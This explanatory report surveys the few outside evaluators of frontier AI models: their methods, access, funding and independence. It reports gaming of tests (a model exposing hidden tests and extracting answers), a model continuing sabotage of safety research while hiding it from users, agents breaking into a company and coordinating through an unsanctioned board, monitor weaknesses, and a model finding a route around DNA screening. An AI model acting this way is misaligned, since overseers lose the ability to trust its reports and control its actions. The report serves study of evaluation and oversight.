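# The small group of AI evaluators that serve both developers and governments

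## What do outside evaluators of AI models do?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Researchers give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyze its responses. The companies that train and release the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are called developers. They run many evaluations themselves, and before a major release they often let a few outside organizations test the model too. The results help a developer decide whether to release the model and what protections to add. Many of the results appear in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to report on its testing.

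Outside evaluators include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. Apollo Research focuses on deception by AI models, SecureBio on biological risk, and Irregular, a security company, on hacking. Several of these organizations also advise governments, test for them or receive money from them, so a developer and the government that might regulate it can rely on the same few specialists.

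### Who does the testing

Developers do much of the testing themselves. OpenAI's staff tested GPT-5.6, a family of three models released in the summer of 2026, in biology, hacking, the automation of AI research and many other areas. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) presents the outside evaluators' findings in short passages after the in-house results. The outside evaluators supplied evidence, but OpenAI decided the models' ratings under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rulebook for severe risks. It rated them "High" in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, and below "High" in AI self-improvement.

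Government institutes test AI models or set methods for testing them. The main ones are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European AI Office. UK AISI tested Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, before release under a standing partnership with OpenAI. Government institutes can also draw on government expertise in national security, which UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists as an advantage unique to government bodies.

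Third-party evaluators such as METR and SecureBio are not part of the developer or the government. The term is used loosely, though, and UK AISI, a government body, also describes its own work as third-party evaluation.

### One evaluation from start to finish

METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates both how evaluators work and how an evaluation can go wrong. METR mainly wanted to find out whether Sol could do AI research and development without human involvement. A model that could might speed up the development of its own successors faster than anyone could check them. OpenAI reserves its highest risk level, "Critical", for self-improvement on that scale.

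METR used a set of software tasks called Time Horizon 1.1 to find the model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by the time a human would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon does not measure how long the model can run.

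OpenAI let METR (2026) use the final version of Sol through an API, a connection for sending requests to a model on the developer's servers. It also gave METR a "railfree" version without the usual refusals, the model's raw chain of thought (the text it generates while working through a problem), a guide to setting up the software in which the model runs commands, and written answers to a questionnaire about risk.

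The measurement became unreliable because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, either by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. Excluding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

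METR treated none of these figures as robust. Instead, it used benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the Critical level. That conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on numbers from OpenAI, whose model METR was evaluating.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text before publication. METR understood the review as a check for confidential material and said it changed no conclusions as a result. In the system card, dated July 9, OpenAI published its own one-paragraph summary with a link to METR's report. The summary covers the unusual rate of cheating, METR's refusal to rely on the time horizon, and the verdict on automated research. OpenAI added that the cheating may come from better instruction-following and from training meant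 to make the model persistent. It left out METR's remark that the model had shown a tendency to conceal misbehavior. It also left out all three estimates, so someone who reads only the card won't learn how little the main test settled.

### Four kinds of work

The Sol evaluation was mostly a capability test, the most common kind of work outside evaluators do. SecureBio ran another on OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5, with access to pre-release versions from April 2 to April 9, 2026. Its staff gave the model practical tasks, such as writing code to operate a laboratory robot, and written exams. One exam had 322 questions on practical virology, and the model scored 52%, higher than every human specialist who had taken it. Three biologists with doctorates also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the model. Irregular tested whether Sol could find and exploit unknown flaws in current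 software and hardware, and Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges. Scores like these are lower bounds. OpenAI acknowledges in its card that better prompting, further training or longer runs could reveal abilities that neither its own tests nor its partners' had found.

Other tests check whether a model misbehaves when it has the chance. Apollo Research tested Sol for deception, sabotage and "sandbagging", which means deliberately underperforming to hide an ability. In one sandbagging test, Sol's accuracy did not fall when Apollo gave it an incentive to answer incorrectly. UK AISI placed Sol in the middle of AI safety research tasks where sabotage had already begun, and the model actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs. In 76% of those cases, the model mentioned the sabotage in its reasoning but not in its messages to the user.

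Such results are harder to interpret than exam scores, because a model may behave well only when it detects a test. Apollo found that Sol's reasoning referred to being under an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may recognize tests less often, or it may just say so less often, a caveat that OpenAI passed on in the card.

In a risk report review, an evaluator checks a developer's written argument that some danger is low. Anthropic argued in 2025 that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was "very low but not negligible", and METR (2025) reviewed the case with access to both the redacted and unredacted drafts. METR again worked from an unredacted version for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later Claude Opus 4.6. METR assessed whether the information was adequate and the analysis rigorous,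 and also reviewed the redactions planned for the public version. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the automation of research in the same way.

A review of this sort starts from the developer's framing of the problem, which limits what it can turn up. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* the evaluator made the assessment itself, of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use inside their own companies. (An agent is a model that works through long tasks on a computer with little supervision.)

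Outside evaluators also investigate incidents after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an AI company. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they were trying to understand independently how the agents had behaved and how they had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. METR and OpenAI published their separate findings on the same day in August, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

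### Levels of access

What an evaluator can find out depends on what the developer lets it see and do. At the lowest level of access, the evaluator can only send queries to the finished model, much as a customer would.

Testing a version of a model with fewer safeguards can produce completely different results. One of SecureBio's tasks asks a model to design genetic sequences that evade the screening tools of companies that sell synthetic DNA. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol meant for launch refused outright. The railfree version, which had fewer safeguards, set a record on the task and on most attempts identified a known but inconvenient way around one commercial screening program, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Testing only the launch version would have shown that the refusal worked, but not what the model could do if someone got past it.

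The raw chain of thought is also very useful. UK AISI found that monitoring systems that could read Sol's reasoning were much more reliable at catching unwanted behavior than systems that saw only its actions.

Higher levels of access include the developer's internal documents and data, such as unredacted risk reports and records of past incidents, and conversations with its staff. According to The Decoder, METR wants still more access for a thorough inquiry into an incident like the Hugging Face attack: the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews, and automated searches of the training data for similar behavior. An embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside the developer, may get several of these kinds of access at once.

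METR uses the Sol results to argue for deep access. It found Sol's cheating somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported such behavior, which suggested that the company would also catch worse behavior. If a later model appeared to misbehave much less, METR would have to determine whether it had improved or had learned to evade the monitoring. METR thinks a conventional test before release cannot settle that question because the evidence is in the developer's internal systems.

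Time also limits what evaluators can test. The AI Security Institute sorts its tests into three tiers. Automated checks take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality control and reporting. Tests that include manual work by specialists take one to two weeks. The most thorough assessments, which can include experiments on how much a model helps human users, can take several weeks. SecureBio had one week with GPT-5.5, which was enough for the lower tiers at best.

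### Where the evaluators came from

Beth Barnes left her research job at OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral outside organization should develop evaluations. She told TIME that she had also been one of OpenAI's more openly critical employees and expected to be more effective outside the company. She started alone at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a safety research organization, and the project was named ARC Evals. It first focused on whether a model could replicate itself by earning money, acquiring computing power and using it to run copies of itself. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI gave ARC access to several versions of the model. ARC Evals became a separate organization, METR, in December 2023 and had 20 employees by March 2024.

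Apollo Research started at the end of May 2023. It became known that November, at the UK government's AI Safety Summit, for showing that a language model under pressure could strategically deceive the person it was working for. At the same summit, 29 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that made the builders of the most powerful systems responsible for testing their safety.

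Britain began building its AI Safety Institute's testing team that month; the institute took its present name in February 2025. The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, and the two institutes agreed to work toward joint testing. Both needed expertise that the new evaluation organizations had. These organizations have worked for both governments and developers since the field began. Within a year of its founding, Apollo Research had a contract with the British institute to build deception tests and had also probed an OpenAI product for weaknesses before its release (Apollo Research, 2024). METR had also partnered with the UK government by early 2024.

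### Why outsiders, and why METR would not call it an audit

One reason for outside testing is that a developer has an interest in the result. UK AISI adds that independent testers can verify a company's claims, give a fuller picture of a model than the company alone would, and keep governments informed about what is coming. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* adds that outsiders' specialized knowledge helps them think of new ways to probe a system.

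The tests have limits no matter who runs them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to generalize results much beyond the specific settings of a test. UK AISI considers the science too young for anyone to certify a model as safe.

METR declined to call its early work an "audit". In accounting, an auditor has a formal role and a right to see the books. METR wrote that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, and described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. The testers worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so they had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what they found. Nobody had formally expected the findings to affect a release decision. The testers also had too little access for a proper evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 system card that they could not train the model further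 for their tests and never had the released version, which was better at solving problems. METR's priority was to develop the science of evaluation, and it thought it could do that without being an auditor.

Not every evaluator shared this reluctance, and Apollo Research was publishing papers on AI auditing in the same period. But METR has held to its position. By 2026 it had access to the final version of the model it was testing, and OpenAI's summary of its findings appeared in the system card next to the company's own results. METR was still bound by a non-disclosure agreement, however. In a note attached to the Sol report, it said that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should therefore not rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

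## Which organizations work for both developers and governments, and why are there so few?

Dual-serving evaluators are outside evaluators that work with at least one developer and at least one government. Three organizations have well-documented work for both: METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI progress and builds tests to measure it. Nine others do related work: SecureBio, Irregular, Redwood Research, Transluce, Scale AI, FAR.AI, Gray Swan, RAND and Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Most of the nine have publicly documented ties only to developers, or none at all.

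### Who works with whom

METR has the widest range of links. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies with which it has run pilot risk assessments. It also has a partnership with UK AISI and a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. It has looser government ties as a member of California's Cybersecurity Task Force and of a consortium organized by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. Membership in the consortium doesn't mean that METR has tested anything for the US government.

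METR often works with developers. Its *Featured Research* includes six joint projects published between October 2025 and August 2026, and four of them concerned Anthropic. In one of those four, from March 2026, METR attacked the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, to test how robust those systems were.

Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 system cards to which Apollo contributed between August 2024 and July 2026. Twelve are for OpenAI models, three for Anthropic's and one for Meta's. Apollo's documented government work is older, since the contract to build deception tests for the British institute dates from its first year. If that contract has ended and nothing replaced it, Apollo no longer works for both developers and governments.

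Unlike the other evaluators, Epoch AI mostly measures how capable models are rather than how dangerous they are. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025, a mathematics benchmark built for OpenAI, and a small pilot for Anthropic. It also lists consultations for the European AI Office in 2026 and for the British department that houses UK AISI in 2024 and 2025. Epoch also worked on a software engineering benchmark with METR, another of the three evaluators that serve both developers and governments.

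Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI builders, has a government link but no named developer. It agreed to develop new tests with the US AI Safety Institute. Developers of any size could then have Scale run the tests and choose whether to share the results with the government. The announcement presented this as a way for governments to avoid building their own costly testing operation.

The other documented links are with developers. SecureBio tested several OpenAI models in 2026, most recently in the fall, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Redwood Research and METR each sent one researcher into OpenAI that summer to examine its internal monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements OpenAI signed in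 November with Transluce and three others. CNBC reported that Anthropic had already chosen Faculty as its first embedded evaluator.

| Evaluator | Developers | Governments | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta (2025–2026), Amazon (undated). Source: METR | UK AISI, European AI Office (ongoing, undated). Source: METR | Dual-serving |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI (2024–2026), Anthropic (2025–2026), Meta (2026). Source: Apollo Research | UK AISI (by 2024). Source: Apollo's own 2024 account | Dual-serving, if the government work continues |
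| Epoch AI | OpenAI, Google DeepMind (2024–2026), xAI (2025), Anthropic (2024). Source: Epoch AI | European AI Office (2026), UK technology department (2024–2025). Source: Epoch AI | Dual-serving |
| Scale AI | | US AI Safety Institute (undated). Source: Scale AI | Government link only |
| SecureBio | OpenAI (April–November 2026). Source: SecureBio | | Developer link only |
| Irregular | OpenAI (July 2026). Source: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card | | Developer link only |
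| Redwood Research | OpenAI (July–August 2026). Source: CNA | | Developer link only |
| Transluce | OpenAI (November 2026). Source: ITPro | | Developer link only |
| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic (September 2026). Source: CNBC | | Developer link only |
| FAR.AI | | | |
| Gray Swan | | | |
| RAND | | | |

A link may exist even where the table has a blank cell. RAND, for example, has done research for the US government since the 1940s, although that alone doesn't mean it tests AI models for it. Published lists can also have gaps, and Epoch's may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Most of the entries come from the evaluators themselves, who have more reason to mention a well-known partner than to mention that a partnership has lapsed.

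### How often the same names come up

The same few evaluators also test one release after another. OpenAI and Anthropic released five of their most capable models between July and November 2026, and each model had at least one outside tester whose name is public.

Five evaluators tested GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) cited METR's testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave UK AISI and Apollo their own sections. SecureBio also tested GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI, METR and the less familiar Frontier Design tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

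| Release | Outside evaluators on record |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, UK AISI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | UK AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November) | METR, UK AISI, Frontier Design |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | SecureBio |

This tally counts an organization once per release, however much work it did. It includes government institutes and any evaluator named by the developer, in the press or in its own report. Two versions of a model that share an underlying system, such as Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, count as one release.

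By these rules, METR, SecureBio and UK AISI each tested three of the five models. Apollo tested two, while Irregular and Frontier Design tested one each. Those first three account for 9 of the 13 appearances, or 69%. METR, SecureBio and Apollo account for 8 of the 10 appearances by third-party evaluators.

The figures for individual evaluators are minimums. The 69% figure is even less certain, because a few more named evaluators for Mythos 5.1 or GPT-6.2 could raise or lower it. OpenAI also has a large influence on the tally because it made three of the five models. A fairer measure of the industry would use the latest system card from each of the five largest developers, including Google, Meta and xAI.

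Little is public about who evaluates Google's and Meta's models. Meta used Apollo, one of the regular evaluators, for its Muse Spark model. But Google had AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute test its Gemini model, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Neither of those two evaluators appears in the tally above, so evaluation may be less concentrated across the whole industry than at OpenAI and Anthropic.

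A count of names also leaves out testers whom the developer doesn't name. Google described the outside groups that tested its Gemini 1.5 Pro model in 2024 as coming from academia, civil society and business, without naming them. A name also doesn't show how much the evaluator did. Apollo includes Claude Opus 4.6 in its list of system cards, but notes there that it declined to provide any formal assessment of the model.

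### Taking part in a test and controlling it

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for studying how much control each evaluator has over its tests, which a count of evaluators doesn't show. The framework is called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence.

Power has two parts. Design authority is the right to decide what counts as harm, which tasks to use and how to score them. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access the test needs. Access covers the terms on which others provide those resources, and adequacy covers whether the test is rigorous and suits the place where people will use the model. An evaluator is independent to the extent it can choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and keep going without anyone's approval.

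The researchers applied this to two sets of public documents. They screened more than 200 candidate sources on AI evaluation in Africa, assessed 47 and kept 12 projects from 2022 to 2025. Three people coded each project separately, then resolved their disagreements. The researchers also coded what each of ten government institutes did in three joint testing exercises run by the international network of AI safety institutes, which gave 29 records.

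Only two of the African projects reached a high level of independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda ran one, and the other was SAfriSenti, a language project in South Africa. Both projects controlled their infrastructure as well as their design. Projects that designed their own tests but relied on other people's resources reached only "partial" independence. AfroBench, for instance, covered 64 African languages, but its team ran it on temporary credits from two providers.

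The joint exercises divided the work in a similar way. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analyzing the results. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the 2025 exercise on AI agents, but there is no record that it ran a model in any of the exercises. There is no record that Canada's did either, so national wealth can't fully explain the division. Automated scoring in the agent exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had people who could spot errors in Kiswahili, but it did not control the scoring tools. India, where Telugu and Hindi are spoken, was not a member of the network.

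The evidence is limited because the sample is small and an institute may have done work that nobody wrote up. Documents also can't show whether Kenya and Canada were prevented from running models or chose to do other work. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Beyond that, the cases show that control over design was never enough by itself.

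The study does not cover METR, Apollo or similar organizations, although a follow-up study of evaluators in rich countries is planned. Under its coding rules, an evaluator controls a philanthropic grant but has at most partial control over credits from a provider, because the provider can withdraw them. METR designs its own tests and is funded mainly by donations, but it gets its models and a great deal of free usage from developers, so it would probably be rated "partial", like AfroBench.

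### Why so few organizations do this work

The most basic barrier is that developers decide who may test an unreleased model, for how long and in what form. None of the African benchmarking projects had access to a model before its release, so their results came too late to affect the release. None had access to the inner workings of a commercial model either. NPR found that evaluators face a "lopsided power dynamic" with developers and have no uniform rules to rely on.

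Developers tend to invite evaluators who have been invited before. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR acknowledges that its work relies on strong working relationships with developers. Newcomers find these relationships hard to build. When OpenAI picked four outside organizations for deeper access in November 2026, two of them were METR and Apollo, which had been testing its models for years. A company has good reason to prefer evaluators it knows when it gives outsiders access to its systems, so this isn't necessarily favoritism.

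Security concerns make invitations from developers harder to get. Developers worry that an evaluator's staff could carry trade secrets to a rival, especially if the evaluator works for several developers. CNA reported that in the pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the company had someone accompany the two visiting researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. Each visitor therefore takes up staff time and adds some risk, which discourages developers from inviting many.

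Some of this barrier may be technical and removable. The Gemini test was "double-blind", meaning AVERI kept its questions secret from Google, and Google kept the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) secret from AVERI. After both sides approved the code, the encrypted questions and the weights went into a sealed computing environment at Google, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the model's answers. A developer needs to trust the evaluator much less with this setup. But the test was small, and AVERI's report to Google was confidential, so the public got no safety score. The method also suits a fixed list of questions better than an investigation in which researchers read internal documents and talk to staff.

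Good tests are also expensive. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of the nonprofit's main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. Epoch AI received a $600,000 grant in July 2026 for computing alone.

Much of the expense comes from human baselines, which are records of how well or how quickly people do the same tasks. METR's time horizon depends on them. To test whether a model can do 40-hour engineering tasks, an evaluator may have to pay an engineer for about 40 hours per task. It can estimate the time instead, but then the result is only as good as the estimate. As models improve, evaluators need longer tasks, which makes each baseline more expensive. METR had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol partly because its tasks were already too short.

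The evaluator also has to have everything ready in advance. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, delivered its first findings four days later, and delivered its final report on November 13. An organization that started writing its biology tests when access began would have had little to offer.

These costs apply mainly to tests of severe risks in the newest models. Sunbird AI's main study used about 20 hours on a high-end processor, and the SAfriSenti team had no outside funding. Many universities and small companies can run narrower evaluations like these, which is one reason the field of AI testing is much bigger than the part that serves developers before a release.

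Evaluators also compete with developers for people who know how to train the most advanced models and get the best performance out of them. CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, while some developers employ thousands and have raised tens of billions of dollars. Developers probably hire many of the people evaluators also want.

However, there is less direct evidence for this cause than for the others. Pay gaps and lost candidates rarely become public, and some people move in the opposite direction, as Beth Barnes did when she left OpenAI. The pool is visibly small. For example, METR now lists Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's researcher in the Hugging Face investigation, among its technical staff.

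### A shortage of evaluators or a shortage of access?

Developers and evaluators have disagreed about which of these barriers matters most. In the field's early years, one argument in Anthropic's defense was that the company would gladly work more with outside evaluators but lacked widely respected organizations to work with.

METR accepted part of this, saying that it was short of capacity and could not promise to be available at short notice to test every leading developer's models thoroughly. But it considered the developers' willingness to share access and information a bigger bottleneck than its own staff or expertise. It suggested work that would take little of its time, such as commenting on a company's draft safety policy, going through a checklist of good practice, or having one METR employee observe from inside the company. Developers could have accepted those offers without waiting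 for the field to grow. METR also did not want to discourage competitors by taking up the whole field.

The record of that period mostly supports METR. For about a year after its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude, it seems to have had no special access to unreleased models. METR was asking for more access at the time, which suggests that the gap wasn't due to a lack of staff. The early collaborations did burden developers. By one participant's account, Anthropic was rebuilding its systems while METR was trying to use them, and both organizations kept changing their points of contact. But these problems arose because both organizations were young and growing, and they don't show that METR had nothing useful to contribute.

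Even a tiny team can find a lot once it has access. In 2026, the two researchers from METR and Redwood spent three weeks examining OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards in use, but they did not verify the fixes.

SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request. The versions with full protections had refused all along, so the missing layer of defense did not expose customers.

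By late 2026, staffing had become a somewhat greater constraint. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo assigned six people to its new assessment at OpenAI for four months. If each leading developer wanted a team of that size from each of several evaluators, organizations with a few dozen employees would soon run out of people. Access also remains a limit. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. METR's old reply was right for its time and is still partly right, but a developer that now offered full access to every qualified evaluator would struggle to fill the places.

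### New entrants

Demand for evaluators rose sharply in the fall of 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and the promises that followed. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to bring outsiders into their companies, and on September 29 the heads of six large technology companies signed a White House accord that includes working with an independent auditor or evaluator. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC he expected an "influx of capital" into the field.

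Vals AI, a for-profit company, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its benchmarks measure how well models do the tasks of particular industries, which helps companies choose a model for their lawyers or accountants. Testing whether a model would help build a weapon or evade its overseers takes a different skill, so Vals's growth does little to reduce the demand on METR or SecureBio.

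Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they run. Under its agreement with OpenAI, its researchers will analyze models during training, earlier than most outside testers get access. ITPro reported that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, whom it will help find and fix faults. Goodfire will also publish findings, but part of its job resembles that of a supplier. Transluce has the more conventional assignment of looking for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI already runs.

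Unlike the nonprofits, Faculty has the backing of a very large firm, Accenture, which can probably supply more people, more quickly, than METR and Apollo together. Faculty's staff will test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. But Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners and have run a joint business group under an agreement announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Faculty would not meet that standard, although it has the most staff to offer of the new entrants.

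## Who pays the evaluators?

Donors pay for most of the work at METR and Epoch AI. Other evaluators also charge the developers whose models they test, and a few have venture capital or a large corporate owner. Governments contribute some money, and developers often let evaluators use their models for free. Any of these supporters can withdraw their support, which puts some pressure on the evaluators.

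### Donations

METR relied almost entirely on donors in 2024. Its tax filing for that year lists $13.6 million in contributions, or 99.7% of its revenue, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The rest was investment income, and METR reported no income from services. It spent $8.2 million, about half of it on pay.

In October 2024, METR announced a grant from the Audacious Project, a group of major donors housed at the nonprofit TED. The group raised about $38 million for a joint effort by METR and RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*. METR's share exceeds the total contributions it reported for 2024, so at least part of it must count toward other years.

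Donors then promised METR much more. On August 14, 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. It plans to spend the money on measuring what AI agents can do, tracking whether AI systems speed up their own development, assessing risks and investigating incidents.

CNBC compared the $71 million that donors promised METR in six months with the $13.6 million from 2024, and Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubled it to get an "annualized" $142 million. Both calculations are shaky because the commitments may cover several years and a good six months of fundraising may not happen again. A better comparison is with the roughly $15 million METR had wanted in 2026 for its three main lines of work, at about $5 million each. Donors promised nearly five times that amount.

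METR names many of its supporters, including foundations such as the Sijbrandij Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. It also lists the UK AI Security Institute, and it receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on the long-term survival of humanity. METR's list doesn't give amounts, so an outsider can't tell whether it could lose its biggest donor without cutting staff.

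Epoch AI does publish donation amounts, and they show how much an evaluator can depend on one donor. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given it about $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The total is about 96% of the donations for which Epoch gives a figure. The true share is a little lower, because Epoch leaves out gifts below $70,000 and gives no amount for Schmidt Sciences. Epoch also earns money from clients, but it would struggle to replace Coefficient Giving's donations.

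Reliance on donors affects an evaluator even if no donor asks for a particular result. At the end of 2024, Apollo Research had enough money for about nine months of work. Its leaders spent so much time raising funds that their technical work and management suffered, according to its *18-month update* (2024). They were still looking for donors who would commit at least $1 million on a recurring basis. An organization in that position has good reason to accept a developer's contract.

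Donors also influence what evaluators study. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* notes that some of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and considers preventing AI catastrophe a major cause. Donors who worry about catastrophe will pay for tests of catastrophic risks, and an evaluator could be tempted to present an unclear result as an alarming one. METR's other donors reduce this worry. Pew and Packard are old, general-purpose foundations, and the Audacious Project mostly funds work unrelated to AI.

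METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising, as Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reported. Pay is probably part of the reason. The highest salary in METR's 2024 filing was about $244,000, and METR has told donors that it must compete with developers for the same people. Much of the donated money will therefore go toward matching the wages developers set.

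### Gifts from developers' employees

METR used to accept some donations from people who worked at the companies it evaluates. In a fundraising post that probably dates from 2025, METR said it was open to such gifts as long as they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. (The post has no date, but a reply to it places the Audacious grant in the previous year.) METR openly cited these gifts as an example of its own conflicting incentives.

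METR no longer accepts donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI, according to its *Why donate?*. The policy had changed by September 15, 2026, when El Destape reported that METR took no money from developers' employees.

The old 50% limit was weak because METR could in theory have depended on developers' employees for almost half its budget. These employees often own shares in their company, and a bad evaluation could reduce the value of those shares. The new rule prevents this dependence and also seems to cover donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends grants.

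METR's refusal covers only current employees of developers, so people with similar interests, such as former employees who kept their shares and outside investors, can still give. It also applies only to new donations and doesn't undo any gifts that METR accepted under the earlier rule.

### Money from governments

METR gets government money in two ways. UK AISI is one of its donors, and the European AI Office pays it for technical help assessing the risk that humans lose control of AI. METR describes the European contract as a small part of its income. These payments probably began after 2024, since METR reported no service income that year.

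Apollo had commercial contracts with governments in 2024. Epoch AI has done paid consulting for public bodies and aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that its donors don't subsidize its clients.

Government money makes an evaluator less dependent on developers, but a government can also change its priorities or cut a budget. UK AISI's support for METR creates a more unusual problem because the two organizations test some of the same models. If their findings disagreed, METR would have to contradict one of its own donors in public. This gives METR a reason to agree with UK AISI, which makes having two evaluations less useful. Nothing suggests that METR has held back for this reason.

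### Fees from developers

OpenAI offers to pay everyone who does third-party assessments of its models, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025). Payment can be money, free or subsidized use of its models, or both. Some evaluators decline payment, and OpenAI says that no payment depends on the results.

That last condition matters because an evaluator that earned more for a favorable report would be close to worthless. But an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please its client. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC what would happen to an auditor who published an unfavorable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Andrew Freedman of Fathom, who wants governments to license evaluators, warned that those who rely on big AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping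 stuff" to stay in favor.

The size of the fees may also stay secret. OpenAI published sample passages from its contracts with evaluators, which treat the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an evaluator that signed such a contract would probably need OpenAI's permission to reveal its fee. OpenAI also mentions published assessments by METR, Apollo and Irregular without saying which of the three it paid. METR has publicly ruled out payment, but readers can't easily find out whether OpenAI paid Irregular, a commercial security company.

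Apollo gained nonprofit status in the United States in late 2024. Its income that year came from donors and from contracts with governments and developers. Most of the system cards Apollo has contributed to are OpenAI's. If OpenAI pays for that work, losing its business would hurt Apollo much more than losing any other developer's.

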